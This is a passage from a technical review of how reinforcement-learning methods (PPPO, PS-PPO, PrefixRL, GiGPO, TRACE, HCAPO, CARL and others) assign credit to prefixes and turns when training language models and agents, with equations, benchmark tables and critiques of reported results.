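The right-hand side is the share of the variance in results explained by the opening. In the earlier example, where two openings succeed 60% and 20% of the time, the two averages are 50% and 33%, and the gap is one sixth, as before. So a gap of more than 27.5 points means the first 15% of the text explains over a quarter of the variance, averaged over the problems. That is a large share, but 15% of a 10,000-token answer is 1,500 tokens, enough for a complete first try at many problems.

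### PPPO

Sun and colleagues' method, PPPO, samples eight answers to each question and takes the first 15% of each as its opening. The model then writes eight continuations from each opening. An opening's reward is the number of correct answers among the original and its eight continuations, from 0 to 9. PPPO normalises these rewards within the group, as GRPO does, and updates only the tokens of the openings. Whenever validation accuracy stalls, PPPO increases the share of each answer that it trains on by five percentage points, up to 35%.

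The summed reward is nine times a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix value, with a third of the noise of a single result.

The abstract reports "accuracy improvements of 18.02% on only 26.17% training tokens". Both figures come from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first is the gain on AIME 2025 over the same model before training, from 35.42% to 53.44%. Compared with DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO whose clipping and length rule PPPO also uses, the gain is 11.36 points. Averages over five benchmarks give a steadier picture:

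| Model | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | PPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.1% | 43.9% | 46.5% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.0% | 60.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.7% | 64.4% | 68.9% | 74.3% |

The 26.17% is the share of tokens that receive a gradient. Since it lies between 15% and 35%, it evidently counts only the tokens in the eight original answers. If the 64 continuations are included, the share is about 4%. Neither figure measures the saving in total computation, because the model still has to write all the continuations. The original answers and continuations together are as long as 50 to 62 full answers per question, compared with 64 for the other methods.

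The continuations seem to matter more than the mask. With one continuation per opening instead of eight, PPPO's average fell from 69.4% to 60.5%, below DAPO's. That run probably also used far fewer answers per update, so its result does not isolate the mask's effect. Sun and colleagues did not try giving the openings this better reward while also training on the rest of the text. As with SPO-tree, some of the gain may come from shorter answers, because PPPO cut their length by up to 18% and answers were limited to 10,240 tokens.

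There is direct evidence that PPPO training improved the openings themselves. A different model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, gained up to 9 points when it continued from the PPPO-trained model's openings, but barely improved when it continued from the untrained model's openings.

### The mask without better evidence

A cleaner test keeps the final reward and changes only which tokens the update covers. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Before the Rollout Ends*, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on software repair. Training on whole trajectories raised the share of issues the model fixed from 44.5% to 49.7%. Training on only the first 40 turns, with the same final reward, raised it to 49.8%. The trajectories averaged about 60 turns, so leaving roughly the last third out of the update made almost no difference.

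A third version stopped each attempt at turn 40 and replaced the final reward with a language model's score for the work so far. It reached 51.6% and used 53% fewer tokens during training. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the scoring criteria for each task by comparing earlier attempts with their test results. The saving doesn't account for that work. The scores agreed with the tests on only 61% of pairs of attempts, but they distinguished between attempts in many groups where the tests gave every attempt the same result. The 1.9-point gain comes from one training run on each of three splits of the data, and the reported margins of error leave out variation between runs.

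Distillation offers another comparison, because a teacher gives every token its own signal and no late mistake can distort it. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student trained on different stretches of its own answers, with these scores on AIME 2024:

| Tokens in the update | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.3% | 40.8% | 40.0% |
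| First 1,024 | 26.3% | 32.5% | 34.8% |
| Second 1,024 | 14.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Third 1,024 | 18.8% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| Fourth 1,024 | 9.4% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Last 1,024 | 17.9% | 23.8% | 23.8% |

Among stretches of the same length, the beginning is clearly the most useful to train on, but by step 20 training on the whole answer was well ahead of training on the beginning alone. Later stretches were also at a disadvantage because short answers may end before reaching them.

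### PS-PPO: a shorter update with the same average

The random cuts and reweighting in *PS-PPO* also train a model on beginnings, but only to save computation. If H is the cut-off and ξ the probability that it falls at token t or later, the update for an answer i is

$$\hat g_i=\sum_{t\le H}\frac{1}{\xi_t}\,\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

Dividing by ξ keeps the average update the same as for the full answer but adds noise. If cross-terms between tokens are ignored, the variance increases by (1/ξ − 1) times a token's squared gradient, which is seven times the squared gradient for a token kept in one update out of eight. PS-PPO therefore sets the probability ξ high where gradients are large and the final result is still uncertain, while keeping the average length within a set limit and never letting ξ increase along the answer.

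The choice of probabilities turned out to matter more than the correction itself. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens:

| Training | Average tokens kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.9% |
| GRPO | all | 36.0% |
| DAPO | all | 37.4% |
| Fixed cut, no correction | up to 512 | 34.8% |
| Uniformly random cut, corrected | 512 | 35.7% |
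| PS-PPO | 512 | 37.8% |
| PS-PPO | 128 | 37.9% |

The uniform cut gives the right gradient on average, but it keeps the last possible token in only one update out of 1,024 and multiplies that token's gradient by 1,024 when it does. PS-PPO's lead over DAPO is equivalent to about one extra problem on a 30-problem benchmark, so the two are best treated as equal.

With a budget of 128 tokens, a PS-PPO update took 1.77 seconds, compared with 3.23 for DAPO, and peak memory was 15% to 17% lower. With answers of up to 4,096 tokens, PS-PPO took 2.39 seconds and DAPO 7.78. These times exclude generating the answers, which takes as long as before. On tasks scored by a learned reward model, PS-PPO was faster but earned slightly less reward than DAPO.

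### Supplying a beginning that works

When a model never solves a problem, the final reward gives no useful signal about either half of an attempt. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore start the model partway through a correct solution. Their method, PrefixRL, uses prefixes of successful attempts, whereas SRPO resets to points in the model's own failed attempts. They chose 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed 512 times each, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem. From each solution they took three prefixes, ending at random points 40% to 80% of the way through. They then trained the model on continuations from these prefixes and on full attempts at the same problems.

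They mask the supplied text because the current model would almost never write it. Only successes were saved, so if the original model solves a problem with probability p, a right answer is 1/p times as common in the saved data as in fresh samples. The correct importance ratio is therefore p, which is typically below 1 in 500 on these problems. With weights this small, the model learns very little from the saved answers, and in practice training on them also became unstable. Imitating the answers before reinforcement learning made the model's outputs much less varied. With the mask, the model trains only on freshly sampled tokens. *POPE* (2026) likewise uses the beginnings of human-written or other reference solutions as guidance, without training the model to imitate them.

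Setlur and colleagues prove that if one policy can write all the saved answers, any policy that maximises success across problems with and without supplied prefixes also maximises success on the problems without them. The result applies to a perfect policy, which solves every problem either way, so it does not guarantee that a partly trained model will begin well on its own.

In the experiments, even a model trained only on problems with prefixes improved on the same problems without them, though this took longer when all the prefixes were long. The update never trains the opening directly, so this effect depends on shared parameters. On one problem, over half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, but the model gradually dropped that approach in favour of one it had originally used less than 2% of the time, so it was not just copying the prefixes.

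With total compute held equal, including the search for correct answers, the Llama model's unaided solve rate on the training problems was 45 percentage points higher than that of the strongest baseline, which was trained to imitate the saved answers before reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025 it led by 12 points. In InT's tests, valid prefixes of failed attempts showed no benefit, but a prefix of a successful attempt may already contain the key idea. In Setlur and colleagues' examples, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included such an idea, then jumped.

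### Keeping success near one half

A fixed prefix becomes too helpful as the model improves. AdaPrefix-GRPO, the method that Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, proposes, adjusts the length during training so that about half of the attempts succeed. Without division by the standard deviation, which Beliaev omits, a right answer has an advantage of about 1 − p and a wrong one −p. The average squared advantage is

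$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

This is the variance of the reward. It is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at one quarter when p is one half. It also limits how much the model can learn, because the average update is the covariance between the reward and the log-probability gradient. In any direction, this is at most √(p(1−p)) times the gradient's standard deviation. But it is only a ceiling, and a higher reward variance means more noise as well. Beliaev does not regard the argument as a proof and relies on an experiment with different targets:

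| Target success rate | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1−p), relative to the peak | 44% | 75% | 94% | 100% | 94% | 75% | 44% |
| Accuracy on new problems | 41.9% | 44.7% | 46.5% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 45.1% | 43.8% |

The margin of error is about three points, so anything from 37.5% to 62.5% may be equally good.

Every ten updates, the software compares the recent success rate with the target and lengthens or shortens the share of the reference solution that it supplies. Harder problems get a somewhat longer prefix than easier ones. A mask covers the supplied text, and over the last fifth of training the prefixes shrink to nothing. The results below are for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that trained on about 6,800 hard problems, with equal computation for each method and no prefixes in the test:

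| Training | New problems of the same kind | MATH-500 | AIME | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 57.8% | 6.5% | 6,200 |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 63.7% | 10.1% | 7,900 |
| Fixed prefixes | 36.2% | 65.4% | 13.7% | 8,000 |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2% | 70.1% | 17.2% | 4,400 |

AdaPrefix-GRPO's lead over fixed prefixes is statistically clear only in the first column. Because its continuations are short, it made about 240 updates on the budget that gave GRPO 112, but GRPO remained far behind even with as many updates. AdaPrefix-GRPO also had more information than GRPO, because its prefixes came from reference solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, while GRPO saw only their final answers. The fixed prefixes came from the same solutions, so that comparison is a fairer test of the controller. Beliaev points out that the target itself is limited, since succeeding half the time on the last few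 lines may teach less than succeeding half the time on a whole problem.

### When the model should also learn the supplied text

Training on a supplied beginning can work better than masking it. In *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to continue from points in a stronger model's successful attempts. On TextCraft, a game about crafting items, the model succeeded 66.3% of the time when they masked the teacher's actions and 81.6% when they also trained on them. On ALFWorld, the success rates were 52.6% and 70.3%.

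The weight on the teacher's actions was the absolute value of the continuation's advantage, so those actions became more likely whether the continuation succeeded or failed. This makes the method closer to imitation, so its results aren't evidence for giving a beginning the same credit as its ending. On TextCraft, plain imitation did slightly better, at 83.9%, and imitation followed by ordinary GRPO reached 86.6%. Most of Wang and colleagues' results come from single runs, but they show that training a small model to finish tasks doesn't always teach it how to begin them.

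### Why both kinds of update can help

The gradient of the probability of success has two parts, one for reaching a prefix and one for continuing from it. PPPO follows the first part, using continuations to estimate each prefix's value. Suffix-only training holds the prefix fixed and follows the second part, so both methods can work.

Gains from choosing better openings and from continuing them better can also add up. In the example with two openings, choosing the better one 60% of the time instead of 50% raises overall success from 40% to 44%, and raising the success rate from each opening by four points brings it to 48%. Training the choice of opening helps more when a model's openings differ widely in value, and training the continuation helps more when the model reaches good positions but often fails to finish. If the model never reaches a good position on its own, someone has to supply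 one.

Masking alone explains little of the gains, whether it covers the beginning or the end. Yao and colleagues saw no change from masking the end, and R3L gained little from masking the beginning. PPPO and SRPO also collect several results from the same prefix. The average of those results shows how good the prefix is, and the differences between them show which endings work. PPPO uses only the average, SRPO uses only the differences, and SPO-tree trains on both.

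## Experiments with agents that act over many turns

In each turn, an agent writes some reasoning and a command, such as a search query or an edit to a file, and the environment returns an observation, such as a list of results or an error message. Turns are the natural unit of credit because the environment responds to the whole command, not to its separate tokens. Trainers mask the observations because the model didn't write them.

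The table shows how long attempts get. The ALFWorld figures come from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the WebShop figures from *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the web search figures from *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from Zhang.

| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
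| Hard competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000 to over 30,000 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | up to 50 | can exceed 20,000 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | up to 15 | – |
| Web search | up to 60 tool calls | up to 48,000 |
| Software repair, one set-up | 64 on average | 131,000 on average |
| Agent tasks in general | 10 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |

Attempts are often much shorter than these limits. Tao and colleagues' search agents averaged 4.5 tool calls per attempt in one set of 830 evaluation attempts. Much of the evidence on credit for single turns therefore comes from attempts of fewer than ten turns.

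### Going back to an earlier turn

Comparing continuations from the same point is harder once an agent has changed files, databases or web sessions. Zhang distinguishes three ways to return to an earlier point: feeding the text back into the model, resuming the exact state of the software that was generating it, and restoring a saved copy of the environment. Feeding the text back can give slightly different results from resuming, and neither undoes a change to a file. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they differ by chance. Chen and colleagues found that a Nemotron model's scores varied by 3 to 5 points depending on how the server grouped requests, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

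Restoring environments also adds work. Suppose a trainer samples nine continuations after every turn of a 64-turn attempt, as VinePPO does after every step of a solution. If all the continuations finish at turn 64, they contain about 18,000 new turns. If the environment can't be saved and copied, the trainer must also replay about 18,000 earlier commands to reach the starting points. Replaying works only if the tools give the same results each time, which is realistic for a simulated house but not for a live website. Searches of a fixed document collection don't need to be replayed, because they change nothing and restoring the text is enough.

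### Many decisions, one return

Chen and colleagues also work out how much noise a shared return adds when an attempt contains K independent decisions. Decision i is right with probability q, in which case r is 1, and otherwise r is 0. The only reward, R, is the number of right decisions. Trajectory-level credit gives every decision the same advantage, A, which is R minus its average and splits into two parts:

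$$A=\underbrace{r_i-q_i}_{\text{own result}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\ne i}(r_j-q_j)}_{\xi}$$

The first part is the decision's own result, and ξ is luck in the other decisions. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of decision i. Since ξ is independent of that decision and averages to zero, the average of gξ is also zero. The expected update is therefore the same as if the decision had received only its own result. The variance, however, is larger:

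$$\mathrm{Var}(A\,g_i)=\mathrm{Var}\big((r_i-q_i)\,g_i\big)+\mathbb{E}\|g_i\|^2\sum_{j\ne i}q_j(1-q_j)$$

If the decisions are equally uncertain, the last sum has K − 1 equal terms. The variance therefore grows linearly with K, and so does the number of samples needed to estimate the gradient to a given precision. A constant baseline cannot remove the extra term, because that term depends on how the other decisions turn out.

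Suppose every decision has an even chance of being right. With three decisions, a right decision gets an advantage of −0.5 if the other two are wrong. With 32 decisions, a right decision gets a negative advantage 36% of the time.

The derivation assumes that no decision affects the situation the agent faces in the others, and that the reward is the number of right decisions. Both assumptions fail for real agents. A bad first search changes everything the agent reads later, and many tasks succeed only if every essential decision is right. In those tasks, a right decision makes no difference if another essential decision is wrong, so the useful signal also shrinks, and the amount of training needed can grow exponentially with K.

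Chen and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with five options per decision and groups of 16 attempts. With a separate reward for each decision, the learner reached 90% accuracy in 240 attempts regardless of K. With a shared return, it needed 240 attempts at K = 1 and 1,312 at K = 32. The increase was 5.5-fold rather than 32-fold, probably because the noise falls as the other decisions become reliable. With ten times the data, the shared-return learner also reached over 99% accuracy at K = 32.

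### Training one chosen turn

Chen and colleagues' experiments with language models concern a different problem, which is finding the turn worth training. Besides the tasks in which a detail is missing until the next turn, their tool-use benchmark has others in which a tool is missing. Before training, they sampled eight actions at each of the two turns and four continuations of each action. From the variance between the actions' average rewards, they subtracted the part due to luck in the continuations. They then trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on each turn separately:

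| Missing item | Turn trained | Variance due to the action | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | before it arrives | 0.010 | 14.0% → 9.5% |
| Tool | after it arrives | 0.027 | 14.0% → 28.3% |
| Detail | before it arrives | 0.036 | 43.5% → 47.3% |
| Detail | after it arrives | 0.000 | 43.5% → 44.5% |

In both tasks, training the turn with the higher variance worked better. Those two results are averages over four training runs, while the other two come from single runs. The best turn to train also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the turn before the tool arrives, and accuracy rose by 4.4 points.

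On the missing-detail task, training on all turns and crediting each turn with the rewards that came after it gave a nearly perfect score on the practice problems (0.997, compared with 0.77 for single-turn training) but only 45.0% on the benchmark. Training the model to imitate fixed correct responses at the chosen turn lowered the missing-tool score by 6 points, because the model became too likely to call the tool. With Nemotron, an update on whole trajectories cost 16 to 30 times as much as an update on one turn.

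Each of these tasks has only one decision of the relevant kind, so K is 1 and the experiments don't test the noise result. The experiments also depend on a reward designed for the chosen turn, which most tasks lack. Four other methods derive credit for turns from information already available in ordinary training.

### GiGPO: comparing actions taken in the same state

Agents often return to the same place, such as a page of search results or a room. Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, gathers all visits to the same environment state across a group of attempts and compares what followed. The advantage of the action at turn t of attempt i is

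$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}+\omega\,\frac{R_{i,t}-\mathrm{mean}_s(R)}{\mathrm{std}_s(R)}$$

The first term comes from GRPO. In the second, the mean and standard deviation are taken over every visit to the state s, and the return from turn t onward is discounted, so success counts for more if it comes sooner. The weight ω is 1. In Feng and colleagues' shopping example, one agent opens the wrong item, goes back, and then opens the right one. Another goes to the next page and never finds the item. GiGPO ranks opening the right item highest, then opening the wrong one, which took longer to lead to success, and then going to the next page.

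Finding the repeated states and computing the second term took 0.54 seconds of a 363-second training iteration. That is about 0.15%, not the 0.002% that Feng and colleagues report, but it is still negligible. The table shows success rates in percent over three runs with groups of eight attempts:

| Model and training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 56.8 ± 3.8 |
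| GiGPO | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 65.0 ± 3.2 |
| GiGPO without standard deviation | 86.1 ± 4.7 | 67.4 ± 4.5 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 3.2 |
| GiGPO without standard deviation | 90.2 ± 2.3 | 75.2 ± 3.8 |

These gains are large, but they depend on the baseline. In the R3L comparison, GRPO alone brought a Qwen model of the same size to 93.3% on ALFWorld.

GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state, so it needs states that recur. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the distinct states had only one visit. Early in training, some states recurred because agents went in circles, and one state could have more than 50 visits. Late in training, most states had six to eight visits because all eight attempts followed much the same route. If all eight also take the same action, the comparison measures only chance differences in what happens later. The comparison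 can also be unfair, because a shopping page with one turn left is worth less than the same page with ten turns left.

In open-ended search, agents word their queries differently and rarely see the same results. Feng and colleagues say that GiGPO becomes GRPO if no state recurs. But every attempt starts from the same state, so by their definition the first turn always has a full group. On that turn, GiGPO's second term largely repeats the first, which doubles the weight on the opening action, as TEMPO does. Tao and colleagues trained search agents with GiGPO and found that it did worse than GRPO with both models they tested. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping states that are similar but not identical.

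### TRACE: how predictable the right answer has become

Tao and colleagues' method needs no repeated states. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the initial model reads the attempt so far and computes the average log-probability ℓ of the tokens in the right answer. The gap d is −ℓ plus a small constant. The value of a prefix and the credit for the next turn are

$$V_k=\log\frac{d_0}{d_k},\qquad \delta_k=V_{k+1}-V_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

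A turn that halves the gap earns log 2, or 0.69, wherever it occurs. The credits add up to the total change from start to finish, so useless extra turns can't raise the sum. In one stalled attempt, a reworded query brought up the answer and earned +5.44, while the next tool call earned only +0.02.

TRACE then averages each turn's credit with those of the next two turns, giving later turns less weight, so that a search gets some credit for a useful page the agent opens afterwards. Turns near the end also receive a share of the final result. TRACE multiplies the total by 0.2 and adds the product to the GRPO advantage.

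The table shows scores on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions about a fixed document collection, and average scores across BrowseComp-Plus and three benchmarks that use the live web.

| Training | 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B, average | 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
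| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, removing TRACE's credit for changes in the gap lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score to 30.0, the same as GRPO's. Looking too far ahead lowered it to 28.9. Most of these results come from single runs, but TRACE beat GRPO on all four benchmarks with both models.

The value in TRACE measures how easily another model can predict the answer, which can differ from the agent's chance of success. A page that mentions the right name in passing may raise this value, while a clue that needs two more steps of reasoning may leave it unchanged. Over 830 attempts, the summed credit had a correlation of 0.71 with success. This is evidence that the total credit tracks success, but it doesn't show that the credit went to the right turns.

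One failed attempt in Tao and colleagues' experiments shows how the method can put most of the penalty on the wrong step. The agent was asked how many of three women had a certain surname. It searched a page for the surname, found no match and answered 0, but the page was incomplete and the right answer was 2. The search received −4.05 and the answer −1.09. Searching was reasonable, but the agent was wrong to treat the empty result as proof that none of the women had the surname. The search received the larger penalty because the empty result also misled the frozen model.

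TRACE also requires a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the same measure would work for a program spread over several files.

### HCAPO: judging each turn once the outcome is known

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the model itself to judge past turns. Their method, HCAPO, shows the model the successful outcome and computes how likely it would then be to take each action. The idea comes from a 2019 method for classical reinforcement learning. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the probabilities with and without knowledge of the outcome is

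$$\rho=\frac{\pi(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{\Pr(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

If these probabilities were exact, the ratio would separate skill from luck. For example, in a state where the agent usually succeeds 40% of the time, a guess that is right one time in ten has a ratio of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, even when it happens to be right.

HCAPO's estimate is much cruder. It divides an action's probability in hindsight by the average for all actions in the same attempt, rather than by that action's probability without hindsight. Suppose an attempt has two actions. The routine one has a probability of 95% whether or not the model is shown the outcome, and the crucial one rises from 20% to 60% when it is. The exact ratios are 1 and 3, but HCAPO would give 1.23 and 0.77, so the routine action would get more credit. A model that has been shown the answer may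 also assign a high probability to a lucky guess. *GraphHCA* (2026), a later method, identifies estimating these probabilities as the practical difficulty of hindsight credit.

HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the attempt's discounted reward, compares the product with the group's average, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. In a failed attempt the reward is 0, so the product is 0 for good and bad turns alike. In a successful attempt, a mask removes negative hindsight credit, so a wasted turn keeps its full GRPO advantage. HCAPO therefore distinguishes turns only by giving extra credit to some turns in successful attempts.

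With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, HCAPO had a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. On WebShop it reached 73.8%, above the 72.8% that Tan and colleagues list for GiGPO. They leave out the result for GiGPO without the standard deviation, which was higher, at 75.2%. They copied the baseline scores from earlier papers. They also report that HCAPO averaged 48.3% on seven sets of search questions, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO, but HCAPO's seven scores in their table average 47.3%. HCAPO is thus about as good as GiGPO and clearly better than GRPO. Scoring the actions took only 8.3% of the training time, because the model reads text without having to generate any. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's reasoning ability, and that prompts containing the outcome are unlike those the agent is normally given.

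### CARL: updating only the uncertain decisions

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first measured how much each decision affected the result. At 294 points in 70 search tasks, they resampled the agent's next action and then let it continue with its most likely choices. The choice of action barely affected the reward at more than half of these points. It made a large difference at about a tenth of them, where the standard deviation in reward was above 0.4.

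Measuring this throughout training would take too much computation, so CARL uses the agent's uncertainty about its next action (its entropy) instead. It starts with a few complete attempts, then repeatedly branches from the point with the fewest sampled actions relative to its entropy until it has 16 endings. In this tree, the value of a point is the average value of its branches, and an action's advantage is the change in value, as in VinePPO. CARL trains only on actions from points where it sampled more than one.

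With a 4-billion-parameter model and up to 32 actions per attempt, CARL scored 59.2 on average over seven sets of questions, compared with 57.4 for GRPO. CARL updated on 32 actions per question, compared with 115 for GRPO, a reported reduction of 72%. But it had to generate 141 actions per question instead of 115, so the reduction applies only to the update.

Shen and colleagues changed one part at a time in a version limited to 10 actions:

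| Version | Score | Actions generated | Actions updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| CARL | 58.4 | 81.8 | 32.0 |
| CARL, updating all actions | 57.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| CARL, branching at random | 56.2 | 91.2 | 30.1 |
| CARL, final result as the reward | 52.9 | 65.8 | 45.5 |

The selective update raised the score by about one point. Without the values from the tree, the score fell well below GRPO's, so choosing which actions to update did not make up for having worse evidence about them.

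Uncertainty is only loosely related to importance. The effect size that Shen and colleagues report implies that a decision that mattered had higher entropy than one that didn't about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An agent can be uncertain between two wordings of the same query, or make a serious mistake with full confidence. CARL is unlikely to branch at a confident mistake, and it never corrects a mistake where it doesn't branch.

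### A good query and a misreading

Suppose an agent has to find out where the architect of a town library was born. The right answer is Leeds. A good first search returns a page that names Hale as the architect and Reed as the builder.

| Attempt | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | searches for the architect | searches for Hale | Leeds | 1 |
| B | searches for the architect | mistakes Reed for the architect and searches for Reed | York | 0 |
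| C | searches for the architect | searches for Hale | Leeds | 1 |
| D | searches for opening hours | searches for the town | Hull | 0 |

Attempt B begins with a good query and then misreads the results. Its first two turns would receive these advantages:

| Method | Good query | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GiGPO | −2.00 | −2.41 |
| TRACE, change in value only | +0.69 | −1.39 |
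| TRACE, complete | −1.30 | −1.60 |
| HCAPO | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| CARL, if it branches after the query | +0.33 | −0.67 |

GiGPO compares B's misreading with what A and C did on the same results page, which adds −1.41 to GRPO's −1. But it also compares the first turns of all four attempts by their final results, so B's good query gets a second −1. Over the whole group, the query's total credit is still positive because A and C each give it +2.

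The table's values for TRACE are calculated by assuming that the first search halves the gap and the search for Reed quadruples it. The change in value alone separates the two turns as intended. But in an attempt this short, looking ahead passes part of the later loss back to the first search, and the share of the final result increases the penalty further. If the misreading came ten turns later, neither effect would reach the first search. Its penalty would then be only slightly smaller than under GRPO, because the GRPO advantage has five times the weight of the turn credit.

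HCAPO doesn't distinguish between B's turns because B failed. The figures assume that HCAPO weights its two terms equally and rates the turns of A and C alike.

If A, B and C are three branches from a single copy of the query, CARL gives the query a positive advantage. Two of the three succeed, so the value after the query is 0.67. The value after D's search is 0, which makes the starting value 0.33. The query's positive advantage depends on the agent being unsure how to read the results. If the agent is confident that Reed is the architect, CARL may sample only B's continuation. The good query then gets a value of 0, the same as D's search, and the update leaves out the misreading. Shen and colleagues found that the choice of action matters less, on average, when the agent is about to read than when it is about to search, so a method that branches at important decisions will tend to branch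 before searches.

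## Training stability: training curves and developers' reports

Most of the comparisons so far use scores from the end of training or from the best point during it, but some runs break down before the end. In these runs, the reward rises for about a hundred updates, then stalls or drops, and the model's text may turn into nonsense. Researchers call this collapse, and some blame it partly on penalties for correct early steps.

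### A collapsed run

Shi and colleagues plot a GRPO run on ALFWorld that shows the usual symptoms:

| Measurement | Meaning | GRPO run |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | success at the task | began to rise around step 100, then stuck near 0.4 |
| Gradient norm | size of the change that a batch calls for | above 400 near step 190 |
| KL divergence | distance from the reference model | above 10 after step 200 |
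| Clip fraction | share of updates that clipping cancels | up to 30% |

If the KL divergence is averaged per token, as is usual, a value of 10 means that the tokens the model generated were typically about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely under the reference model than under the trained model. R3L started more slowly, but its reward climbed quickly after step 120 and reached about 0.9. Its gradients stayed smooth and its KL divergence stayed low.

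This GRPO run is not typical, since GRPO scored at least 0.72 on ALFWorld with every Qwen model in the main comparison. The clip fraction suggests that the run used stale attempts (ones generated by an older copy of the model), because importance ratios start at 1 on fresh attempts, so there is nothing to clip at first. Shi and colleagues attribute R3L's stability to the combination of masking the prefix and amplifying successes. But the curves compare only GRPO and the complete method, so they can't show what the mask contributes.

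### When most attempts fail

Shi and colleagues trace collapse to groups in which most attempts fail. A penalty lowers the probability of the tokens the model chose, and the freed probability moves to other tokens, which may also be wrong. Suppose an agent takes one wrong action 90% of the time and divides the other 10% equally among twenty alternatives, one of which is right. If penalties bring the wrong action down to 50% and the alternatives share the freed probability equally, each rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, so the right one gets only a twentieth of what was freed. Entropy rises from 0.6 to 2.2 nats, roughly the change from an even choice between two options to an even choice among nine.

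They call this rise "entropy collapse". Most researchers use that term for the opposite, a loss of entropy as the model settles on a few outputs.

A rise in entropy can also be useful. In the example, the right action is now five times as likely, so the agent will find it sooner and the reward can then reinforce it. The rise becomes a problem only if penalties keep spreading probability faster than successes concentrate it.

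GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, which makes it harder to defend the claim that failures overwhelm the few successes. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each, for a total of −2.65. Groups in which every attempt fails contribute nothing. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on its failures alone, it learned well and its outputs stayed varied, although it could already solve most of its problems.

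### Amplifying the successes

R3L's remedy is to increase the advantages of good attempts by a factor α, which Shi and colleagues set to 3:

$$\hat A(\tau)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } \tau \text{ has the highest reward in the group}\\ \alpha\,A(\tau) & \text{if } A(\tau)>0 \text{ otherwise}\\ A(\tau) & \text{if } A(\tau)\le 0\end{cases}$$

Here τ is an attempt and A its GRPO advantage. They derive a condition for the successes to outweigh the failures:

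$$\alpha>\frac{(1-p)\,|\bar A^-|}{p\,\bar A^+}$$

where p is the share of attempts with a positive advantage, and the barred terms are the average positive and negative advantages. They estimate that the right-hand side ranges from about 1.2 to 3.0, which would make 3 a safe choice. But since the advantages add up to zero, the right-hand side is always exactly 1. Their estimate assumes that an average failure has at least as large an advantage, in absolute terms, as an average success. At p = 0.25, it actually has a third of the size.

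On fresh data with right-or-wrong rewards, there is also no contest for the successes to win, because rewards and penalties push in the same average direction. Amplification then changes the size of the step and the noise in it. These are the advantages in a group of eight:

| Successes in the group | Each success, GRPO | Each success, R3L | Each failure, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +3.00 | −0.38 |
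| 4 | +1.00 | +3.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | +3.00 | −2.65 |

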